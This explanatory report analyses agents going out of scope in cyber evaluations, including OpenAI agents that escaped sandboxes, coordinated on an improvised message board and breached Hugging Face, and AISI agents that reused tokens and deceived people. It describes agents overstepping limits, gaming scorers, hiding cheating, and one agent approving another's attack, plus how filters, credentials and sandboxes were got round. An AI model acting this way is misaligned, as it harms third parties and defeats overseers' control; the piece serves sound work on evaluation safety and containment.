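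According to OpenAI, AISI authorised agents to attack the specified simulated networks but not to interact with systems outside them. The prompt conveyed part of this limit by listing systems in and out of scope, but in some runs the lists wrongly excluded the intended entry point. The prompt didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

In its technical report, quoted by Inside AI Policy, AISI acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, or to take care when they might be dealing with real people. It also calls social engineering "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft". AISI had therefore asked its agents to act as experts in a field where deception is an ordinary technique.

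AISI explains in the same report that the need for such instructions wasn't clear in advance. The models weren't helpful-only versions, and their developers had trained them to follow a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. AISI therefore expected safety training to keep the models within limits that the prompt didn't state. It did in most runs, but Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

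A complete list of prohibitions is hard to write because few people would anticipate actions like those of GPT-5.6 Sol. It reused an access token, a kind of password for software, that another company's agent had left in public view. It also registered accounts with outside internet services and exposed a server on its test machine, which held attack code, to the internet. OpenAI reports that AISI counted these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and because the task didn't require them.

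### Did the models break any rules?

After reading the prompt, Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He calls this "genie behavior", after the genie in stories who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Inside AI Policy gives an everyday example in which someone in Australia asked an AI agent to book a place in an early-morning gym class, and the agent hacked into the gym's system and removed another person's booking, which the user had not intended.

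Schneier makes the argument more carefully in an interview with the same outlet. He agrees with AISI that the agents exceeded the scope of their assignment, and adds that they broke no explicit prohibition. The deception doesn't surprise him, since attackers routinely deceive people and a model that knows about attacks will know about deception. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was also unsurprised that models with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets.

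Schneier's reading is hard to dispute as a description of the prompt, but the prompt wasn't the only source of rules. AISI says GitHub, the website where developers host and review code, confirmed that some of the agents' activity violated its terms of service. Under ordinary rules of engagement, a human tester also couldn't defend an attack on a third party outside the list of permitted targets by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

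The results for the other models are awkward for the loophole argument too. AISI tested seven models, and the five besides Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 44 runs between them without a single out-of-scope action. If they had gone out of scope as often as Mythos 5 did, AISI would have expected about nine such runs. Some of these models may simply have been less capable of carrying out a long attack over the internet. Even so, the gap in the prompt can't by itself explain why one model made so much use of it. (The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker, because a model with its rate of one in 35 could easily complete 44 runs without an incident.)

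Anthropic judged Mythos 5 by a stricter standard than the wording of its prompt in the case of the malicious PyPI package at Irregular. That judgement doesn't cover the AISI evaluation, but there the same model also tried to reach its target by planting code in software that others might install. Anthropic mostly blames the test setup for its three incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers want. But it says the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and it plans more training to correct this.

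Schneier and Anthropic can both be right, because Schneier is mostly asking what the evaluators forbade and Anthropic what a well-trained model should avoid even if nobody forbids it. Anthropic's standard is more useful for a model that the public will use, since ordinary users will write far vaguer instructions than AISI did. The gym customer, for example, presumably never thought to rule out hacking.

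They may disagree more seriously about the cause. Schneier thinks models misinterpret instructions because they don't understand context. The PyPI run provides some evidence against this. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable and "surely not the intended solution". It seems to have understood the evaluators' intentions well enough, but then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated. One run can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a model may understand the intended limits and still find a reason why they don't apply.

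### What better wording can and cannot do

AISI's technical report says that clearer instructions might have prevented what its agents did. Anthropic is more confident about its own incidents and says that a clear statement of scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, because AISI named the networks in scope and Mythos 5 still went beyond them in about a fifth of its runs. Some of the task instructions were faulty, but that explains at most part of this, since some agents went out of scope even when their instructions were correct.

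OpenAI measured a large drop in attacks on outside infrastructure when it used ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, which is better evidence that instructions matter. But it changed the two together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the prompt's wording.

A broader rule would probably work better than a longer list of prohibitions. AISI, for instance, could have told its agents to attack only the listed networks, treat everything else as real and off limits, and use the internet only to download tools. It could also have told them not to use or create outside accounts, publish anything or contact anyone. These instructions would cover borrowed tokens and false identities even if nobody had foreseen them. At Irregular, Anthropic told the agent that there was no internet connection, which was wrong because the evaluators were mistaken about the network. An instruction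 to stop and report any connection would have been correct despite that mistake.

Such rules change what the test measures. An agent that stops to ask doesn't retrieve the flag, so a simple scoring program would record a failure even if the agent could have succeeded. Evaluators could count these runs separately, as they can with refusals. If they forbid social engineering, they don't learn how well a model does it, although real attackers use it constantly. To test it, they would have to build simulated people for the agent to deceive. Irregular likewise considers internet access critical to some realistic scenarios. Pignati adds that replacing internet access with a fixed set of tools could reveal the intended solution, and very specific prohibitions might also give hints.

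Evaluators would also struggle to show that a new prompt works. If Mythos 5 goes out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, 13 runs in a row without an incident would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, since the old prompt would produce such a streak only about 5% of the time. Meeting the same standard would take 104 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, at one run in 35, and about 70,000 for a problem as rare as the one Anthropic found. These figures assume that runs are independent, which wasn't quite true at AISI, where some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind.

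Schneier accepts that a better prompt might have prevented the deception AISI saw, but he doesn't think any wording can work universally, because so much depends on context. AISI is nevertheless reviewing its evaluation prompts for ambiguity about scope, according to Pignati, who advises treating stated scope as "a hope, not a control" and making forbidden systems unreachable. This advice is hard to reject when failures are rare, because evaluators can check in minutes whether a network blocks a connection but might need tens of thousands of runs to find out whether an instruction stops the agent from making one.

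## How impossible tasks and persistence push agents out of scope

An agent that can capture the flag by attacking its listed targets has little reason to look elsewhere. If the intended route is missing or too hard, it can either fail within its limits or look for a way to succeed outside them. A simple scoring program gives zero both to an agent that stops and reports a broken task and to one that tries everything and fails, so a persistent agent will keep searching. Once it has used up the obvious ideas, more of the remaining routes will be ones that nobody meant to offer.

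Evaluators want some of this behavior, because good hackers succeed by noticing what a system's designers overlooked, and a test of hacking should reward that. But an agent looking for oversights may find one in the test itself, or in a third party's server, before it finds one in the target.

### How training can reinforce unintended routes

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model solves a task as intended in 30% of attempts and gets a passing score by an unintended route in 1%. About 97% of the rewarded attempts then use the intended solution, so training mostly strengthens that behaviour. If a missing file makes the intended solution impossible, only attempts that take the unintended route still earn a reward, so training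 can strengthen only that route.

OpenAI found tasks like this when it reviewed the training of the models behind its July incident. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Another agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to online documents it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking into the server that supplied its software packages. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but says that unreliable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it hard to ensure that every task in a large training run has a proper solution.

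Solvable tasks can also push agents out of scope if they contain a shortcut. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. Instead, it gained access to the hidden copy, submitted it unchanged and earned a reward.

In one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in unintended ways more often as training went on. Reinforcement of this behavior would cause such a rise, but growing ability might too, since a more capable agent finds more openings. Anthropic has more direct evidence. It built a simplified simulation of the intrusion around a task with no honest solution, and none of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage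 reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. Flawed training can evidently create this tendency, but because this model was trained to cheat on purpose, the result is weak evidence of how much damage ordinary training mistakes do.

### ExploitGym and its unsolved tasks

The test OpenAI was running in July, ExploitGym, may have contained many tasks with no solution. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives the agent a program and an input that triggers a known flaw. The agent has to turn this into an attack that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a flag. Another AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the assigned flaw and not an easier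 one.

Many flaws can crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. Working attacks are so hard to write that the researchers didn't have one for every task, and they warned that some of the flaws might not be exploitable.

Models handled such tasks differently. Claude Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped early. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved 7, fewer than the 15 its predecessor solved. Claude Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 minutes and solved 157. Developers who want high scores therefore have a strong reason to train agents that don't give up.

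The more persistent models also strayed from the assigned flaw in more runs. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them by a route other than the intended one, and Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them by another route. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for entirely new ones. Wang and colleagues didn't count these runs as successes but regard them as an important sign of ability.

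OpenAI later checked the warning about unexploitable flaws against its own results. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used during the intrusion. If agents discussed N tasks in all, then the share of each group that came up was

- unsolved tasks: 0.93N / 198
- solved tasks: 0.07N / 700

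Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 47. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. (Because 93% is a rounded figure, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.)

However, a task that no model has solved may still have a solution. When Wang and colleagues published their results in May 2026, the models they tested had solved 239 tasks between them. OpenAI's figures imply that models had solved 700 by the time of its report. If OpenAI counted solutions in the same way, at least 461 of the tasks that no model solved in the May study did have a solution. OpenAI names "the presence of impossible tasks" as one of the conditions behind the incident, but its figures can't establish that any task was impossible. The distinction may not matter much to an agent that has nothing left to try, because a task beyond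 its ability looks much the same as one with no solution.

Part of the ratio may also be because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that hasn't may keep working until its budget runs out and so have longer to find the message board and post there.

The check on how agents had captured their flags didn't stop them from cheating either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept it.

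### Longer runs

OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the amount of reasoning itself, this is better evidence about persistence than a comparison between short and long runs would be, since a hard task both lengthens a run and gives the agent more reason to stray.

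Longer runs would produce more incidents even if an agent became no more likely to stray as it worked. If it had a 0.1% chance of trying an out-of-scope route at each step, about 10% of 100-step runs would include such an attempt, compared with 63% of 1,000-step runs. OpenAI's account suggests that the chance per step may also grow, since its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked.

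The incidents at Irregular don't all fit this pattern. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it discovered the real company and attacked it. But Mythos 5 had committed to its plan involving the malicious package by action 67. Persistence also isn't a fixed trait of a model, since Opus 4.7 gave up quickly on ExploitGym.

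Sometimes an agent persists because it can't stop. In Anthropic's January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally caused an address conflict that made its target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and issued an abort command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. With no way to end the task, it looked for other routes to the target and eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

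### How often models cheat in AISI's cyber tests

AISI examined reward hacking in its cyber tests before its own incident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach a goal through a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. An action can count as cheating even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone. Common examples included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer.

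AISI ran each of five models 475 times and used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the transcripts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The security news site CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 67 of GPT-5.4's runs (14.1%), and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports them in 37 of Mythos Preview's (7.8%). AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

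More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its raw ability, which is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic found about reinforcement. Asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

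AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. The review takes time and can't always make a result reliable. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

AISI's most striking example came from a test it had accidentally made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and AISI strengthened its systems afterwards. But on 25 July, four days after AISI published this example, agents began taking out-of-scope actions in another AISI evaluation, which had open internet access and faulty instructions.

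### AISI's mismatched instructions

That evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog, drawing on AISI's technical report, wrote that AISI sometimes gave agents on the new, harder range the instructions for the old one. According to AISI, these agents wrongly believed that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope.

Some agents went out of scope even with the correct instructions, so the mix-up explains only part of the behaviour. Difficulty may explain some of the rest, because an agent with correct instructions can also get stuck. To measure the mix-up's effect, AISI would need to compare how often the same model went out of scope with the right and the wrong instructions, but its incident report doesn't give those rates.

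Anthropic has since tested eight models on two kinds of simulated task that they couldn't complete without exceeding the limits set for them. The first was a CTF task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. The second covered software engineering, data and machine learning work, and running computer systems, and models could complete these tasks only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox.

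| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF task | Attempted sandbox escape in the non-hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An impossible task doesn't force a model out of scope, since the rates of going out of scope in the CTF task ranged from 12% to 82% across models. Mythos 5 did far worse than the others, as it had in AISI's evaluation. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic didn't report rates for a solvable version of the task, so the results show how models differ on an impossible task but not how much the impossibility contributes to their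 going out of scope.

### Do agents need a hacking assignment?

Seven of the eight models given Anthropic's non-hacking tasks tried to leave the sandbox in some runs. The agents that OpenAI asked to complete a spreadsheet and publish a social media post hadn't been told to hack anything either. An agent told to hack might reasonably treat breaking into things as part of the job, but that doesn't explain these cases.

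Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* had addressed the question in March 2026. The company gave agents built on publicly available models routine jobs in the simulated network of a fictional business:

- **Document research.** A lead agent told another agent to find a fact in a document that its account had no permission to open. The second agent reported the problem, but the lead agent kept pushing it to try again. It eventually exploited a flaw in the company's internal wiki to read the document.
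- **File backups.** A user asked an agent to download a file that was in fact malware, and antivirus software blocked it. In some runs the agent found an administrator's password and used it to switch the antivirus software off.
- **Social media posts.** A user asked two agents to include a password in a public post, and a filter blocked the post. In some runs the agents disguised the password so that the filter would miss it.

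None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking. In these jobs, as in the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, the agents couldn't do what the user asked without getting past an obstacle, in this case a security control. A careful employee would have reported the problem and stopped.

Irregular's instructions pushed the agents hard, telling the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. In the backup and social media jobs, the person making the request was also malicious, and the agents usually refused at some point. Irregular says that offensive behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no rates and reports no comparison with calmer instructions. It argues that developers commonly use motivational language because it helps agents finish their work. AISI's instructions were much milder, advising its agents to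 keep trying different methods.

The study is good evidence that an agent can start hacking without being asked to. It can't show how often this happens under ordinary instructions. The high rates in Anthropic's non-hacking tasks come from scenarios designed to tempt the models.

### Checking that a task can be solved

AISI says it is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. The most convincing check is to have a person or a prepared program complete the task with the same instructions and network access as the agent. This would probably have exposed AISI's mix-up, because the old range's instructions ruled out the intended way into the new range.

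Checking that a difficult task is solvable can take longer than running the test. A person checking AISI's company-network range, The Last Ones, would need about 20 hours. The models that Wang and colleagues tested left 659 ExploitGym tasks unsolved, so an expert who spent one working day on each would need almost three years. Even then, failing to find an attack wouldn't prove that none exists. Agents can also steal written solutions, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in not having a full set of solutions, because models are then less likely to have seen the answers in training.

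Dropping every task that nobody has solved would remove the tasks best able to reveal a new ability. If ExploitGym had done this in May, it would have shrunk to 239 tasks and missed most of the progress that OpenAI's later figures imply. Such a rule would also have excluded AISI's Zero Energy range, because its designers hadn't planted a way in, but models solved it.

Evaluators could also shorten runs, but how much ability they would miss depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks late in the run. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after the first 30 minutes, so evaluators could probably stop a weaker model early without missing much.

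An easier precaution is to check automatically that the target responds, the flag is in place and the prompt belongs to the right range. Evaluators can then reserve unsolved tasks for environments with no route to real systems. Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a CTF task with no in-scope solution, to see what a model does when it can't succeed.

Checks before a run can't catch every impossible task. The January task was solvable until Opus 4.6 broke its own target. After that, the model needed a working way to quit.

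## Isolating the test from real systems

A stuck agent can harm outsiders only if it can reach them. Good instructions and training make it less likely to try, but evaluators can also set up their computers and networks to block any attempt. OpenAI had several such protections in July 2026, and its agents still broke out and attacked Hugging Face. AISI's agents did not need to break out, because AISI had given them open internet access.

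### What each layer is for

The innermost layer is the sandbox, which should keep the agent's programs away from the machine that runs them. Evaluators usually build it as a container, a virtual machine, or one inside the other. Containers share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which leaves fewer ways out. OpenAI gave each run its own container. On 9 July one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its container, and later that night a second agent did the same.

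A network filter controls which addresses the sandbox can contact. It has to keep working even if the sandbox fails, so evaluators should run it on separate equipment that an agent can't reconfigure. OpenAI's filter blocked the second agent when it tried to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then got out through a service that the filter allowed.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to prove what they are allowed to do. If every run has its own credentials with few permissions, an agent that misuses them gains little, and the evaluators can tell which run was responsible. OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for the service that supplied software packages. In June, agents used a flaw in that service to give the shared credential an administrator's permissions.

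Evaluators also need to keep agents apart from one another, because they run many copies of a test at once. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a hole in the sandbox, and the evaluators launch 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

On average, about two agents get out if they can't communicate, but if they can, one agent's discovery is enough to let them all out. The number of agents in this example is hypothetical but realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the ExploitGym runs that began in early July.

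The last layer separates the test from the evaluator's own systems, including the software that runs and scores it. An agent that controls the scoring software can pass without solving the task, and one that controls the network can connect to systems outside the test. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI evaluation gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of computers managed as one. They then created network connections that may have exposed part of the cluster to the internet.

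The failure rates of these layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together once in a million attempts. But if all three depend on one service that agents can take over 1% of the time, they will fail together at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI's network filter, its credentials and the separation between its agents all depended on the package service.

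### Sealed, filtered and open networks

Evaluators have three main choices about the network, and the more realistic ones are riskier:

| Network | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | The agent has only the tools that evaluators installed | The agent must break a barrier to reach anyone, unless somebody has left a connection open by mistake |
| Approved list of sites | The agent can fetch common tools and documentation | Each approved site or service is a possible way out |
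| Open | The agent has nearly everything a human attacker has | No technical barrier protects outsiders |

A sealed network can make a model look weaker than it is, because an agent may fail when it lacks a tool that any human hacker would quickly download. Evaluators can reduce this problem by installing many tools beforehand. They also need to check that the network is sealed. Evaluators at Irregular wrongly believed that theirs was. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each run, and cancelled the run if it got an answer, would have caught the mistake.

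The safety of an approved list of sites depends on what an agent can do at each one. Most lists would include GitHub because so much security software is available there, but an AISI agent submitted malicious code to a real project there. A filter that checked only the site's name would have allowed this. Evaluators would need a filter that allows downloads but blocks logins, uploads and posts.

Even a download can carry a message out, because an agent can put text in the address it requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in training that communicated in much the same way. It is safer to copy the necessary material onto a server with no internet connection and let agents read the copy. OpenAI's package service was close to this, but it fetched new packages from the internet when an agent asked for them, so it needed its own connection, which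 the agents learned to use.

### How isolated agents found each other

The package service was Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI ran it on its own machines so that agents could install software without contacting public websites.

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. The next day other agents discovered notes like this one and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had found a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, and the notes helped the method spread. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the first security incident didn't understand its significance.

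That incident came in early July, when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security staff found signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential and blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a second message board, this time by creating folders with messages in their names, which required no special permissions. The main model involved had been in training while the first board existed, so rebuilding the service erased the old messages but not whatever the model had learned from them.

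The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the best source on how the board grew. According to Greenblatt, more than 50 agents joined within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing because the results might help the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

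Agents also overcame each other's hesitation. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it recognised that Hugging Face was not part of its task. Another agent posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, although neither had the authority to approve an attack. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

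About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. Most of the agents on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they were already unusual, and other agents might not accept such an invitation as often.

### What the agents compromised

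The agents' first base outside OpenAI was a rented sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company. A Modal customer was using it to run CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the sandbox open for anyone on the internet to run code in, and that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed publicly and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets when they processed it. Later that day the agents were running their own commands on those servers. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

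| Whose systems | What the agents reached | Limits of the damage, as the companies describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers, with full control of at least one machine; took production credentials and four private code repositories | The only customer data reached was test solutions in five datasets |
| Users of other online services | Four accounts on four services | Agents only read from two of the accounts; no sign of wider effects on the services |
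| OpenAI | Administrator control of Artifactory and a research cluster, with access to stored secrets | No effect on customer data or products |

An agent also changed the code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but the change never reached the software its customers use. The attack lasted about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

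OpenAI says that the incident didn't affect customer data, while Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) repeats Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true because each company is talking about its own customers. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, but METR and Redwood agreed not to examine the extent of the damage, so the public has to rely mostly on the affected companies for that information.

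### Were the agents after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators broadly agree about what the agents did but describe the motive differently. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. In its August technical report, it repeated that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

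Greenblatt and the METR researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Most had also worked out the correct flag from the benchmark's published code, but they held off on submitting it because they expected ExploitGym to also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. The agents hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool this second check.

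OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check. The flags the agents already had would have passed, so attacking Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

The two accounts partly agree. In the summary published with its technical report, OpenAI accepts that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to continue the attack after they had found their flags. There is also some evidence for the simpler explanation, that agents were searching for answers. They asked on the board for public material about their tests, and the customer data they reached at Hugging Face consisted of solutions. But a solution could also help an agent pretend that it had used the assigned flaw. METR and Redwood's explanation is more convincing for agents that already had a flag, because a search for answers doesn't explain why they kept going.

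The investigators' evidence has limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning but spent only six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

What evaluators need to protect depends on the agents' motive. They should keep solutions where no agent can reach them if agents want answers, and also protect scoring code and records of old runs if agents want to understand the scorer. OpenAI could easily have removed part of the temptation. The agents were able to calculate their flags because the test used a default value from the published code. A secret value would have prevented this and left them with no calculated flags to disguise.

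### Open internet access at AISI

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. No agent escaped from this sandbox, and according to AISI none tried to. But the sandbox protected only AISI, because the agents could contact anyone on the internet without escaping it.

AISI chose open access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began acting out of scope.

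Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. His criticism is fair with regard to outsiders. AISI says that open access was standard in its cyber testing, while all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, so the agents told to hack had the fewest restrictions on whom they could reach.

AISI's reasons also don't justify such broad access. An agent can download tools without being able to create accounts or send messages. Human attackers use the whole internet against real companies with real suppliers and employees, whereas the companies in a cyber range are fictional, so contacting a stranger can't be part of the intended solution. Open access did usefully reveal how Mythos 5 behaves when it can reach real people, but the evaluation wasn't designed to measure that, and the people involved hadn't agreed to it.

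Open access also made it impossible to keep the agents apart. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. OpenAI's agents had to misuse internal software to get a message board, whereas AISI's agents could use any public website that accepts posts.

AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attacks failed only narrowly, because of alert people and not because of a technical barrier.

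### What the organisations changed

On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It then removed Artifactory from the sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has fixed the flaw the agents used to reach the internet.

The lasting changes address the indirect route the agents took. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk work from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service. If a test needs web content, agents may only use a service that supplies cached pages. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, which the agents' own machines shouldn't be able to alter. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting the supporting services that agents can reach.

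It lists all this under "Changes made", but describes some of the work as still under way. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades. OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI plans to test the new barriers continuously by having its own models attack them. This is a better test than checking whether a sandbox can connect to an outside address, because OpenAI's old sandbox had no direct connection and would have passed that check. The attacking models need to be at least as capable as the ones under test, since a sandbox that held against an older model may not hold against one as skilled as GPT-6 Astra.

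AISI announced that it would stop granting internet access by default and that evaluators would have to justify it each time. It also promised network controls for its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. The institute tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its regular evaluations. It still switches cyber safeguards off, which fits its view that containment should come from the environment rather than the model.

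Anthropic plans extra training and has a new pre-release test with no permitted solution. These steps should make a model less likely to use an open connection, but they can't close one that somebody has left open by mistake.

OpenAI and AISI each announced their own rules rather than a shared standard for test environments. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend adapting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation, which is sensible but leaves evaluators to decide how much isolation is enough. A common standard could at least specify how to test for indirect routes to the internet and who must approve open access, and require separate credentials for each run.

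### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but supervised their tests poorly and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state is suing under its law against unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

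OpenAI's account supports the claim that the problem was foreseeable for part of the period. JFrog didn't know about the flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI could hardly have predicted each one. But agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May and had taken control of the software by early July, so OpenAI had good reason to expect another attempt when it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

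California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they contacted Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had published a description of the attack without knowing who was behind it.

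Xinhua also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

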